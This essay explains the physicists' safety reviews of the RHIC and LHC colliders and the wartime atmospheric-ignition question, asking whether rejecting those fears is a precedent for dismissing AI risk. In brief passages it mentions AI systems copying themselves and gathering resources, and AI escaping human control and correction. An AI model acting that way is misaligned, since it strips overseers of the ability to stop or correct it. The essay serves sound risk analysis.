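# Particle collider safety reviews as a precedent for dismissing warnings about AI

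## What were the colliders feared to do?

A particle collider accelerates two beams of subatomic particles to nearly the speed of light and steers them into each other so that physicists can study what comes out. Two colliders raised public fears that they might destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, began colliding the nuclei of gold atoms in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, started in 2008 and collides protons, the nuclei of hydrogen, as well as heavy nuclei. Before each collider started, physicists reviewed the fears and rejected them. Anyone who thinks that warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are overblown can cite this history, but the strength of the comparison depends on the physicists' reasons for rejecting the fears.

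### Energy in a very small space

In 1999, Jaffe, Busza and two other physicists wrote the main safety report on RHIC, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (the Brookhaven review, from here on), which they revised in 2000. They attributed part of the public anxiety to confusion between total energy and energy density, the energy packed into a given volume. A head-on collision of two gold nuclei at RHIC involves about 40 trillion electronvolts. That is more than any earlier accelerator could reach, but only about six millionths of a joule, while a fast baseball carries more than a hundred joules. The reviewers remarked that if total energy were the danger, hitting a fastball would be far more dangerous than any collider experiment. But the ball's energy is spread over the whole ball, while the collider's is packed into a space about a hundredth of a trillionth of a metre across,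 and only energy that concentrated could set off anything new.

An even better measure is the energy of collisions between the smallest constituents of the nuclei, the quarks that make up protons and neutrons and the gluons that bind them. The Tevatron, a collider at Fermilab near Chicago, and LEP, an older machine at CERN, had already produced constituent collisions of higher energy than RHIC's. But when two gold nuclei collide head-on at RHIC, hundreds of quarks collide at once, and the high energy density fills a larger volume than in earlier machines.

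Collisions of this kind also happen in nature. Cosmic rays are atomic nuclei, mostly hydrogen with a small share of heavier ones such as iron, that travel through space at close to the speed of light. They strike the Earth's air, the bare surface of the Moon and one another. When a cosmic ray hits a target at rest, much of its energy goes into moving the debris forward. It therefore needs about 20 trillion electronvolts per proton or neutron to match a RHIC collision, in which each side brings 100 billion. Some cosmic rays are that energetic, and they have been arriving for billions of years, which is why they matter so much to the safety argument.

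### The three feared mechanisms

One fear was that a collision would squeeze matter hard enough to make a tiny black hole, which would then swallow the matter around it and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. A black hole is a region where matter is so dense that not even light can escape its gravity.

Another fear was that a collision could trigger vacuum decay. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, and ours might not be the lowest in energy. It would then be like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hillside, stable against small nudges but liable to roll to the bottom after a hard enough kick. If a collision pushed the vacuum into a lower state at one point, the change would spread outwards at the speed of light and in time destroy every form of matter now stable, well beyond the Earth. Nothing in established physics requires our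 vacuum to be like this, but Piet Hut and Martin Rees took the possibility seriously enough to examine it in 1983, when RHIC was still a proposal. Jaffe and colleagues regarded both black holes and vacuum decay as general worries that should be reexamined whenever a new machine reaches higher energies.

The fear of strangelets was specific to collisions of heavy nuclei, and the Brookhaven review gave it the most space. Protons and neutrons contain two light kinds of quark. Theorists have speculated that matter containing many quarks of a third, heavier kind, called strange quarks, might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet is a hypothetical small lump of such matter. Whether it could do harm depends on its electric charge. Ordinary nuclei are positively charged, so they would repel a positive strangelet but attract a negative one.

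In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent criticized how the reviewers had handled risk. He listed five conditions for the strangelet disaster. Stable strange matter has to exist, its stable forms have to include negatively charged strangelets, and a collision between gold nuclei has to be able to make one. The strangelet must then survive the collisions that slow it down in surrounding matter, and it must fuse repeatedly with nuclei into larger negative strangelets until the Earth is consumed. Physicists generally found the theoretical case against the first three conditions convincing. Kent thought the last two would be plausible enough if the first three held.

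### A bound is not an estimate

Nobody could settle these questions by running the experiment. Theory gave strong reasons to think each disaster impossible, but the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, whom Kent quotes, observed that the word "unlikely" does not calm people about a total disaster, however often it is repeated. So physicists looked for a bounding argument, which sets an upper limit on a risk without estimating the risk itself.

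In a hypothetical example, a firm worries that a new kind of lid might make its glass jars burst. It finds a million jars with the same lid that have stood in a warehouse for a year, and none has burst. If each jar had a one in 100,000 chance of bursting in that year, about ten would have burst, and the chance of none bursting would have been about one in 22,000. The firm can therefore be fairly sure that the true chance per jar is lower. If so, and it ships 100 jars, the chance that any of them bursts within a year is below one in 1,000.

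That last figure is an upper bound. The true risk may be one in a million, or it may be exactly zero because the lid cannot build up pressure at all. The warehouse gives no way to tell which, so an estimate would have to come from knowledge of the glass, the seal and the contents. Kent insisted on this distinction between a bound and an estimate for the colliders, noting that the cosmic ray evidence was consistent with zero risk and that the risk was zero if current theory is right.

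A large upper bound on a risk therefore doesn't show that the risk is large. A bound may also be too weak to reassure anybody. Kent proposed testing this by asking whether you would still go ahead if the true risk were as high as the bound allows. A firm can accept one chance in 1,000 of a broken jar, but if a bursting jar would level the town, the firm needs either a tighter bound or some further argument.

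The jar example assumes that the jars in the warehouse are like the jars in the shipment. If the new jars are going somewhere much hotter, a million quiet jars are weak evidence that they will stay quiet too. The collider version is the cosmic-ray argument that the same collisions have already happened many times in nature without disaster. Most of the later dispute was about whether those collisions really are the same. The next section covers the reviewers' calculations for RHIC.

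### The fear of igniting the air

The first man-made global catastrophe that scientists seriously considered, as far as Kent could find, had nothing to do with colliders. In 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, release more heat, and so set the whole atmosphere burning. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to take a train to see Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory, about it. (Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, puts that trip in July 1943; other accounts have 1942.)

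Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked on the problem and found it "incredibly unlikely" that a bomb would ignite the air. He told this story in a 1991 interview, and Horgan published the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. By the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, on July 16, 1945, Bethe was certain the air would not ignite. That morning he worried that a component he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle. Enrico Fermi took joking bets on whether the air would catch fire.

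Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the best-known calculation in a classified report in 1946, after the test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain it in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Fire can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. For the gains, the three considered the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei, which can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts. Nobody had measured how readily such nuclei fuse, so they based the likelihood on the full geometric size of the nuclei, deliberately exaggerating the danger, as was their policy where knowledge ran out. Energy is lost when hot nuclei pass it to electrons, which emit it as X-rays. The X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the "safety factor", shrank as the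 temperature rose, but reaching the worrying temperatures would have taken bombs far larger than any then under consideration.

This is also a bounding argument, although it contains no probability. It sets a generous upper limit on the gains and shows that the losses exceed it. Any remaining doubt was about the argument itself, and the three people who made it admitted to some. They acknowledged a "distant probability" that the air might burn in a more complicated way than they had modelled. In their last sentence, they cited "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" and called further work highly desirable.

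For this further work, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure these fusion reactions, without telling the experimenters directly why the measurements were wanted. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had intentionally exaggerated the likelihood of fusion, and the measured likelihood was indeed lower than the one they had assumed. The measurements were still needed, because the calculated safety margin shrank as bombs grew from the 20 kilotons of Trinity to many megatons.

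In March 1946 Bethe (1946) had made a version of the case to the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, including an early form of the cosmic-ray argument. Air or water next to a bomb reaches about a million degrees, he wrote, while the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. The elements abundant in air and water are also abundant in stars, and if they reacted readily at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up or would shine far more strongly. Even at stellar temperatures, the sun would need several million years to consume its carbon, which is slower than an explosion by a factor of at least 10<sup>14</sup>. This is a natural experiment, a process outside the laboratory that repeats the hazardous conditions with observable results. Bethe counted the stars only as supplementary evidence, because what physicists knew about temperatures inside them was itself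 partly theory. He also limited his verdict to bombs already built or conceived on paper, and said that any improved bomb would need its own detailed examination before a test.

### Compton's three in a million

The number that people remember from this episode comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. In the article, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes, she wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had proved greater than about three in a million, but calculations put the chance slightly lower and the work continued.

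The figure has no clear source. Kent found no estimate of the risk in the 1946 calculation, nor any result from which one could derive an estimate. In April 2000 he asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary. Bethe replied that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Decades earlier, in reply to a 1975 article by the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley that repeated the figure, Bethe had instead blamed Buck for misunderstanding Compton. He wrote then that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Ball also has doubts about the interview, because many of Compton's lines in it match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. But Kent points out that Compton seems never to have corrected the story, although it made him look as if he had gambled with everyone's life.

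Bethe was not always so absolute. Time reported that he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". That is a reasonable way for a careful scientist to describe a conclusion drawn from theory, but listeners may hear a small probability and ask how small. The physics had not supplied a number, wherever Compton's figure came from. The physicist Max Tegmark has since borrowed Compton's name for his "Compton constant", the probability that humanity loses control of a superintelligent AI.

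The philosophical link to AI does not depend on that number. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the last sentence of the 1946 report with OpenAI's safety discussion of GPT-4, a language model the company released in 2023. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström argues that in both cases the people in charge went ahead without knowing that it was safe. He wrongly treats the report as if it had been available before Trinity. Its closing reservation is not evidence of what anybody knew in July 1945, and Bethe, at least, said he had no doubt left by then. But Häggström is right that nobody had measured the fusion reactions by the day of the test, so the confidence rested on theory.

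Someone who dismisses AI catastrophe can draw the opposite lesson from the same story. Clever people had a frightening idea, other clever people did the calculations, and the idea turned out to be wrong, as the collider fears did half a century later. The question is whether the rejection of the collider fears is a model for rejecting fears about AI. The chief AI fear at issue is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them.

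## How did the reviewers conclude that RHIC was safe?

Public worry about RHIC began when several alarmed readers wrote to *Scientific American* about its March 1999 article on the collider. In *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?*, Smith (1999) copied the resulting exchange from the July issue's letters page to a physics mailing list. One of the readers, Walter Wagner, had calculated that RHIC's energy was too low to make a miniature black hole, but he admitted that his calculations might be wrong and asked whether it was certainly too low.

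Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist then at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, answered that black holes were not a credible worry. He then raised a danger that Wagner had not mentioned. He wrote that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would make strangelets, and that one might fear an "ice-9" transition, in which a strangelet grows by converting the matter around it. (Ice-9 is a science-fiction substance that freezes an ocean on contact.) Wilczek thought this disaster implausible too, since strangelets would start out very small and were "not aggressive", but people remembered the comparison. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz suspected in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999) that it had set off the scare.

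On July 18 the *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Big Bang Machine Could Destroy Earth". By then John Marburger, Brookhaven's director, was already assembling a committee of outside physicists, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's bulletin issue *First RHIC End-of-Run Party* (1999). Robert Jaffe of MIT chaired it, and the other members were Wit Busza, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek. Marburger already knew the case for safety and wanted outside experts to check it and set it out in one document. The four also added their own calculations. They finished by October 6, when Jaffe announced in the laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999) that there were no credible mechanisms for a catastrophe and no reason to delay the machine.

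The RHIC reviewers used two kinds of argument, one from theory and one from observation, that a committee had used twenty years before to assess the Bevalac, an earlier accelerator of heavy nuclei. The RHIC reviewers added numbers. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta 2008) describes the earlier committee, which met in Berkeley in January 1978. Two theorists had suggested that very dense nuclear matter might be stable, and somebody had asked what would happen if it could also grow. After a day and a half, the committee agreed that the Bevalac would not make such matter. To grow, the matter would have to be electrically neutral and more stable than any known nucleus, which was very unlikely. Cosmic rays of similar energy had also been hitting the Moon for billions of years, and nothing of the kind had happened.

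### Black holes

A lump of matter is a black hole if its escape speed, the speed needed to break free of its gravity, reaches the speed of light. Physicists measure how close a lump is to being a black hole with the ratio 2GM/Rc², where M is the lump's mass, R its radius, G Newton's constant of gravity and c the speed of light. The ratio is the square of the escape speed divided by the square of the speed of light, so it equals 1 for a black hole. It is about one billionth for the Earth.

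Jaffe and colleagues calculated how close a RHIC collision could come to forming a black hole, using inputs that favour one. They put all the collision's energy, about 10 trillion electronvolts, into a single lump only 10<sup>-15</sup> centimetres across, because relativity flattens a nucleus at RHIC's speed to about a hundredth of its normal thickness. They also ignored the electric repulsion and the motion of the quarks, both of which would resist collapse. Even so, they got 10<sup>-22</sup>, so far below the 1 needed for a black hole that they thought it pointless to refine the number. Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* (2000) said the lump's escape speed would be 10<sup>11</sup> times too low.

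The figure of 10<sup>-22</sup> appears to be a mistake, because the inputs that the reviewers printed give about 10<sup>-33</sup>. Kapusta puts the radius of a black hole with the energy of a RHIC collision at 10<sup>-34</sup> femtometres (a femtometre is 10<sup>-15</sup> metres). The reviewers' lump measured a hundredth of a femtometre, so his figure gives a similar ratio of about 10<sup>-32</sup>. An error of ten or eleven powers of ten is remarkable in such a short calculation, but correcting it strengthens the reviewers' conclusion.

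The reviewers also estimated quantum effects of gravity, using the chance that a collision between two of the particles emits a graviton, the hypothetical unit of gravity. That came to about 10<sup>-34</sup>, again on a scale where 1 would be serious. Their case against black holes rested on theory, though they mentioned that earlier accelerators had never produced any sign of matter clumping under its own gravity. The theoretical case assumed that gravity keeps its familiar strength at distances far smaller than a nucleus, which physicists had to revisit before the LHC started.

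### Counting collisions to rule out vacuum decay

The reviewers trusted theory less on vacuum decay. Theory strongly suggested that triggering it would take much more concentrated energy than RHIC could provide, but physicists knew too little about forces at higher energies to set a firm limit. So the reviewers counted collisions in nature.

Hut and Rees (1983) had worked out the method in *How stable is our vacuum?* Vacuum decay spreads at the speed of light, so if a collision had triggered it anywhere in our past light cone (the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now), it would already have destroyed us. Since we are still here, no collision in that region can have triggered it. Hut and Rees estimated that the region contained about 10<sup>5</sup> cosmic-ray collisions at energies of at least 10<sup>20</sup> electronvolts, hundreds of millions of times the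 energy of two protons colliding at RHIC.

That paper dealt with single particles. Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that he extended the analysis to heavy nuclei in a separate 1984 paper. The RHIC reviewers updated his count and found that about 10<sup>47</sup> collisions between iron nuclei had occurred in our past light cone at RHIC's energy or above. RHIC was due to produce about 2×10<sup>11</sup> collisions in ten years.

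These counts give a bound in the same way as the glass jars did. If every such collision had one chance in 10<sup>47</sup> of triggering vacuum decay, we would expect one decay to have happened by now, and the reviewers took this probability as their limit. (Even at that probability, there would have been a 37 percent chance of no decay so far. For the usual 95 percent confidence, the limit should be three times higher, but the difference hardly matters for a number this small.) Multiplying the limit by the 2×10<sup>11</sup> collisions planned at RHIC gives a bound of 2×10<sup>-36</sup> on the chance of vacuum decay over the machine's lifetime.

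But RHIC collides gold, which is rarer than iron in cosmic rays. The reviewers counted every element with more than 70 protons as "gold" and still estimated only one such nucleus for every 100,000 of iron. A gold collision needs two of these nuclei, so the number of collisions falls by a factor of 100,000 twice, from 10<sup>47</sup> to 10<sup>37</sup>. The bound for gold is therefore ten billion times weaker, at 2×10<sup>-26</sup>.

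Nobody had measured these very heavy nuclei in cosmic rays at RHIC's energies, so the reviewers extrapolated from lower energies, where the mix of elements in cosmic rays resembles the mix in the solar system. They correctly noted that the estimate could be off by many orders of magnitude without changing the conclusion. An error of a factor of a trillion would still leave the bound at 2×10<sup>-14</sup>.

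Physicists have since found more reason to think that our vacuum could decay, but that a collision would not trigger it. In *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, Strumia (2023) writes that our vacuum does seem unstable according to the standard theory of particle physics, because the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, could settle at a much larger value. About a thousand overlapping Higgs particles could start the change, but he finds that the chance of a collision producing them shrinks exponentially with the number needed. He also thinks that the usual counts of natural collisions are too low, probably by tens of orders of magnitude, because they leave out collisions where cosmic rays originate.

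### Four conditions for a dangerous strangelet

The reviewers admitted that a stable, negatively charged strangelet might be dangerous if RHIC could make one. They listed four conditions for this, which largely match the first three on Kent's list, and gave reasons against each.

Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk without outside pressure. It may well exist deep inside neutron stars, where the weight of the star holds it together. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that it might be stable even without that pressure. Ordinary matter could still exist if he were right, because a nucleus could turn into strange matter only if many of its quarks changed into strange quarks at once. Changing just one or a few raises its energy. But in the reviewers' rough calculations, the forces between quarks tended on average to push strange matter apart, and stability required unusual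 values for the parameters of the theory. The reviewers called stability unlikely but not impossible. Experimenters had also searched ordinary matter for leftover strangelets, which would look like much heavier versions of familiar atoms, and had found none.

Small lumps would also have to last, because a collision can only make small ones. Particles at the surface of a lump are less tightly bound than those inside, and a small lump has a larger share of its particles at the surface. Theory therefore suggested that strangelets containing fewer than about 10 to 30 protons' worth of quarks were unlikely to be stable. Crude models suggested that some larger ones, up to about 100 protons' worth, might hold together for a while, but not long enough to do harm. A strangelet would need to survive for about a ten-millionth of a second to leave the collision and come to rest in the surrounding material.

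The strangelet would also have to be negatively charged. Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks have no net charge. Because strange quarks are heavier and take more energy to make, strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them and have a small positive charge. Theorists can make the charge negative in their models by strengthening the forces between quarks, but the same change makes the matter unstable. Wong's *The Safety of Strangelets* reports that in later calculations the Danish physicist Jes Madsen found that medium-sized strangelets must be positive, while light ones are extremely unstable and heavy ones are hard to make in a collision.

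Finally, a collision between gold nuclei would have to make such a strangelet. The reviewers found this the hardest part to believe. Strangelets are cold and loosely bound, while the collision is extremely hot, and they cited a comparison with making an ice cube in a furnace. They also estimated the chance of making a strangelet with the mass of 20 protons, a charge of −1 and 22 strange quarks. At lower energies, each extra proton or neutron in a clump made by a collision cuts the yield by a factor of about 50, and each strange quark cuts it by about another 5. Collisions readily make clumps of two, so this strangelet takes 18 more particles and 22 strange quarks. The yield is 0.02<sup>18</sup> × 0.2<sup>22</sup>, or about one strangelet in 10<sup>46</sup> collisions, a chance of 2×10<sup>-35</sup> over the life of RHIC. This estimate errs on the high side, since it assumes that the clump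 always rearranges itself into strange matter.

Strangelets should be less likely to form at higher energies, because the debris is hotter and flies apart faster. The reviewers therefore thought that RHIC was less likely to make one than Brookhaven's Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS), an older accelerator that fired gold nuclei at fixed targets with much less energy. Searches at the AGS had found no strangelets, setting an upper limit of roughly one per billion collisions. In one theory, RHIC might be more likely to make them, because a hot soup of free quarks could cool by slowly evaporating particles from its surface, leaving the strange quarks behind to form a strangelet. But evidence from CERN indicated that the soup expands rapidly instead of evaporating.

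The reviewers conceded that they knew of nothing that would certainly stop a dangerous strangelet from growing if one existed. The negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb part of it and become positive, then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract another nucleus. Dar and colleagues calculated that at about a third of a billionth of a gram it would be heavy enough to sink to the centre of the Earth. It might eventually turn the planet into a ball with a radius of about 100 metres. Growth might stop if, for example, the strangelet reached a stable size with a positive charge, but the reviewers did not know enough to rely on that.

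The reviewers were confident that a positive strangelet would be harmless because it would attract electrons and form something like an unusual atom. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found one exception in the Sun, where gravity could overcome the electric repulsion and the strangelet might start to grow. He thought the risk was fairly small because someone would have to send contaminated material there, but he pointed out that spacecraft do fly towards the Sun and that engineers might build them with parts from old particle detectors.

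### The survival of the Moon

Cosmic rays hit the Moon's bare rocks, which contain iron. The reviewers estimated that about 10<sup>28</sup> collisions between iron nuclei have taken place on the Moon's surface in five billion years at or above the energy of the AGS. If any of them had made a dangerous strangelet that came to rest there, the Moon would now be a ball of strange matter.

The Moon has undergone far more collisions than RHIC would produce, but a strangelet made there might be less likely to survive. At RHIC the two nuclei meet head-on at equal speed, so the products can be almost at rest. On the Moon a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and most products fly on at close to the speed of light. A fast strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei in the lunar soil before it could stop. The reviewers tried four versions of a formula for the speeds at which strangelets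 emerge. In the most favourable version, a strangelet was three times more likely to survive on the Moon than at RHIC, and in the least favourable it was about 300,000 times less likely. To be safe, the reviewers assumed it was a million times less likely.

| Collision on the Moon | Minimum energy | Number in 5 billion years | Number after the penalty | Bound on the risk at RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
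| Iron on iron | AGS | 10<sup>28</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2×10<sup>-11</sup> |
| "Gold" on iron | AGS | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> | 2×10<sup>-6</sup> |
| Iron on iron | RHIC | 2×10<sup>22</sup> | 2×10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| "Gold" on iron | RHIC | 2×10<sup>17</sup> | 2×10<sup>11</sup> | 1 |

These results are from Jaffe and colleagues, and the bottom row describes the collisions most like RHIC's. A bound of 1 rules nothing out, because no probability can be higher than 1. Gold-on-gold collisions would be an even closer match, but the Moon has too little gold to provide a useful bound. The reviewers relied mainly on the top row because they thought that iron was heavy enough to stand in for gold, and that strangelets were easier to make at low energies than at high ones. Those views are reasonable, but they come from theory, so even this "empirical" bound gets most of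 its strength from theory.

### Supernovae

Dar and colleagues, who worked at CERN, noticed the problem of fast strangelets on the Moon and looked for a place where collisions like RHIC's happen naturally. They found it in the space between the stars, where cosmic rays occasionally run into each other. In a few of these collisions, the two nuclei have nearly equal energies and nearly opposite directions, so a strangelet could emerge at less than a tenth of the speed of light, slowly enough to survive. It would drift to a stop in the thin gas within about five million years. When some of the gas later collapsed to form a star, the strangelet would end up inside and destroy it in an explosion like a supernova.

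Dar and colleagues used the rate of supernovae to put an upper limit on p, the chance that one gold collision at RHIC makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. From the number of heavy cosmic rays, they calculated that ten billion years of collisions would leave 10<sup>-41</sup> × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of space. A star like the Sun forms from about 10<sup>57</sup> cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain 10<sup>16</sup> × p strangelets on average. A typical galaxy has 25 billion stars. If strangelets destroyed the affected stars over ten billion years, the galaxy would lose 2.5×10<sup>16</sup> × p stars a year. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy, and Dar and colleagues reckoned that astronomers would have noticed if strangelets added more than half as many again, or 0.0025 a year, which means p is below 10<sup>-19</sup>.

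Over the planned life of RHIC this gives a bound of 2×10<sup>-8</sup>, or one in 50 million. They also considered the possibility that a strangelet consumes a star slowly, without a visible explosion. The energy would still have to come out as light, and if there were too many such stars, they would outshine the normal ones. On their most pessimistic assumptions, this bound was a hundred times weaker. They concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, or for five million in the pessimistic case. Kent pointed out that their bound would allow a high chance of disaster during so long a run.

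Dar and colleagues accepted only very heavy nuclei at RHIC's full energy as evidence, and these are rare. Jaffe and colleagues thought this too strict. If iron at the energy of the AGS is equally good evidence, the same reasoning gives a bound of about 10<sup>-21</sup>.

### The loopholes

Each bound fails if strangelets have certain properties. The Moon's survival is not evidence of safety if collisions make strangelets only at rest relative to the centre of the collision. All of them would then be slow at RHIC and fast on the Moon, where none would survive. Dar and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, although it contradicted everything physicists expected about how strangelets form, and the reviewers called the assumption "bizarre".

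Kent replied that the lunar bound could fail without any bizarre assumption. It would fail if gold makes dangerous strangelets much more readily than iron does. If only collisions between two gold nuclei can make them, the Moon gives no bound, even if the reviewers were right about the speeds. He also saw no guarantee that the reviewers' formulas for the speeds and for how many strangelets survive were correct.

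The supernova bound holds only if strangelets made in space last for millions of years, until a star forms. At RHIC, a strangelet would need to last only a fraction of a second to reach ordinary matter and start growing. If strangelets normally decay between those two times, the ones made in space vanish harmlessly and the stars provide no evidence about RHIC's safety. Jaffe and colleagues discussed this loophole in the revised version of their report and thanked Kent and Wagner, the original letter writer, for correspondence about it. They found it less unphysical than the loophole for the Moon, but "still highly contrived".

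Kent listed more ways the supernova bound could fail. The bound depends on the cube of the speed below which a strangelet survives collisions, which Dar and colleagues guessed was a tenth of the speed of light. If the speed is a hundredth, the bound weakens a thousandfold, to 2×10<sup>-5</sup>. Strangelets might also become harmless when they absorb hydrogen, which makes up most of the gas in space, yet keep growing when they absorb heavier nuclei on Earth. Or the energy released as they absorb hydrogen might speed them up again until they break apart. Dar and colleagues had considered another possibility, that strange matter is stable only up to about the mass of the Earth. Every star could then have a small strange core without anybody noticing. They calculated that this would require nature's parameters to be tuned to one part in 10<sup>49</sup>.

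A single assumption isn't always enough to invalidate both bounds. A short-lived strangelet would have had as much time to react on the Moon as at RHIC, so the lunar bound still applies to it. Dar and colleagues designed the supernova bound for strangelets that emerge at rest. A critic therefore has to combine at least two assumptions, for example that strangelets are short-lived and that only gold makes them. I don't find that combination outlandish for matter nobody has seen, but there is no positive reason to believe it.

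The reviewers replied that "evading the bounds does not make dangerous strangelet production more likely". This is logically correct, but if the bounds are evaded, they no longer provide evidence that RHIC is safe, and the case for its safety has to rest on the theoretical arguments.

### How much rested on theory

The reviewers accepted this. They wrote that they did not consider the empirical bounds for strangelets central to the case for safety, and that theory alone was enough to exclude the danger. In their first version, before Kent criticized it, they had sounded more satisfied with the bounds. Dar and colleagues, by contrast, thought that theorists lacked the tools to settle whether RHIC could make a strangelet, and they wanted a limit that did not depend on understanding the collisions. Kent's loopholes are a bigger problem for Dar and colleagues than for the reviewers, and Kent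 stressed that he had found nothing wrong with the theoretical arguments.

The reviewers therefore answered the three fears in different ways. They argued against black holes almost entirely from theory, and against vacuum decay mainly by counting natural collisions. Observations supported the case against strangelets, but only under certain assumptions, and the reviewers' confidence came from theory.

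The reviewers acknowledged that physicists had firmly established the laws that govern quarks but could not calculate much about large numbers of them. They trusted such calculations only where the results showed a safety margin of many orders of magnitude. They added that RHIC could be dangerous only if several independent arguments were all wrong. I think "independent" is a little generous, because the arguments about stability and charge rely on the same rough models of quark matter, and a flaw in those models could affect them all. The argument about production is better supported, because it depends on the heat of the collision and on yields that experimenters had measured at lower energies.

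## Why did the LHC need a different argument?

The Brookhaven reviewers' case against black holes assumed that gravity keeps its familiar strength at distances far smaller than an atomic nucleus. In 1998 three theorists had proposed that it might not. Other physicists then worked out that, if the three were right, the LHC could make black holes in large numbers.

### How gravity could become strong

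Gravity between particles is usually expected to become strong only at the Planck energy, which is nearly a million billion times the energy of an LHC collision. Michael Peskin's *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?* explains how Nima Arkani-Hamed, Savas Dimopoulos and Gia Dvali proposed that this could happen at energies the LHC can reach. They supposed that space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, and that gravity spreads into them while light and ordinary matter stay in the three we know. In three dimensions, halving the distance between two objects makes gravity four times stronger. With two extra dimensions it becomes sixteen times stronger, so at very short distances gravity could become as strong as the other forces.

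Strong gravity would let a collision pack enough energy into a small enough space to form a black hole. The theorists who pointed this out, among them Steven Giddings and Dimopoulos, were excited by the prospect. They expected the black holes to evaporate in about 10<sup>-26</sup> seconds, in bursts of particles that would be unmistakable in the detectors. By some predictions, the LHC would make one black hole every second.

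### The answer from Hawking radiation

CERN published its first safety study of the LHC in 2003. The 14-page *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) found "no basis for any conceivable threat" from black holes or strangelets, as Physics World reported. Jes Madsen, one of its six authors, had calculated the charge of strangelets. For black holes, the study relied on Hawking radiation, the predicted emission by which a black hole loses mass. In Stephen Hawking's theory, pairs of particles appear at the edge of a black hole, one falls in, and the other escapes with some of the black hole's energy. The smaller the black hole, the faster it evaporates.

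Nobody had ever observed this radiation. Known black holes are so large that their radiation would be far too faint to detect. Physicists believed in it because several different calculations gave the same result, but Hawking's original derivation used waves of such high frequency that known physics may not apply to them.

Tiny black holes should also decay for a simpler reason. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it. An electron, for example, is stable because no lighter particle can carry away its charge. A black hole made from two quarks has no conserved property that ordinary particles lack, so it can turn back into them. This argument does not depend on Hawking's derivation, but it is still theoretical.

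By 2008 the LHC was almost ready, and Walter Wagner, who had written to *Scientific American* about RHIC, was suing in Hawaii with Luis Sancho to stop the new collider. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN asked what would happen if the theory of decay were wrong. They assumed that the black holes were stable and looked for evidence that they would still be harmless.

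### Why the Earth's survival is not enough

The obvious evidence of safety comes from cosmic rays. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) counted the relevant collisions for the LHC Safety Assessment Group in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, known as the LSAG report. When a cosmic-ray proton with an energy of 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts hits a proton at rest, the collision matches the LHC's design energy of 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV). More than 3×10<sup>22</sup> cosmic rays of 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts or more have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 10<sup>17</sup> collisions in each of its two main detectors, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme on Earth about 100,000 times. Including collisions with every star in the visible universe raises that to about 10<sup>31</sup> times.

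This count treats every cosmic ray as a proton. The protons and neutrons in a heavier nucleus share its energy, so fewer of the heavier rays qualify. But Giddings and Mangano estimate that even if all cosmic rays were iron nuclei, the Earth would have undergone more than a thousand times as many collisions as the LHC would produce.

CERN's *Safety of the LHC*, a page for the public, says "Whatever the LHC will do, Nature has already done many times over". That is true of the collisions, but it omits what happens to their products. Like a strangelet made on the Moon, a black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep moving forward at high speed. If its mass were 14 TeV, the most the LHC could make, it would have more than 7,000 times its rest energy and travel at almost the speed of light. If it had no electric charge, only gravity would act on it. It would be about a thousandth of the size of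 a nucleus, so it would hit something roughly once on its way through the Earth and then fly off into space.

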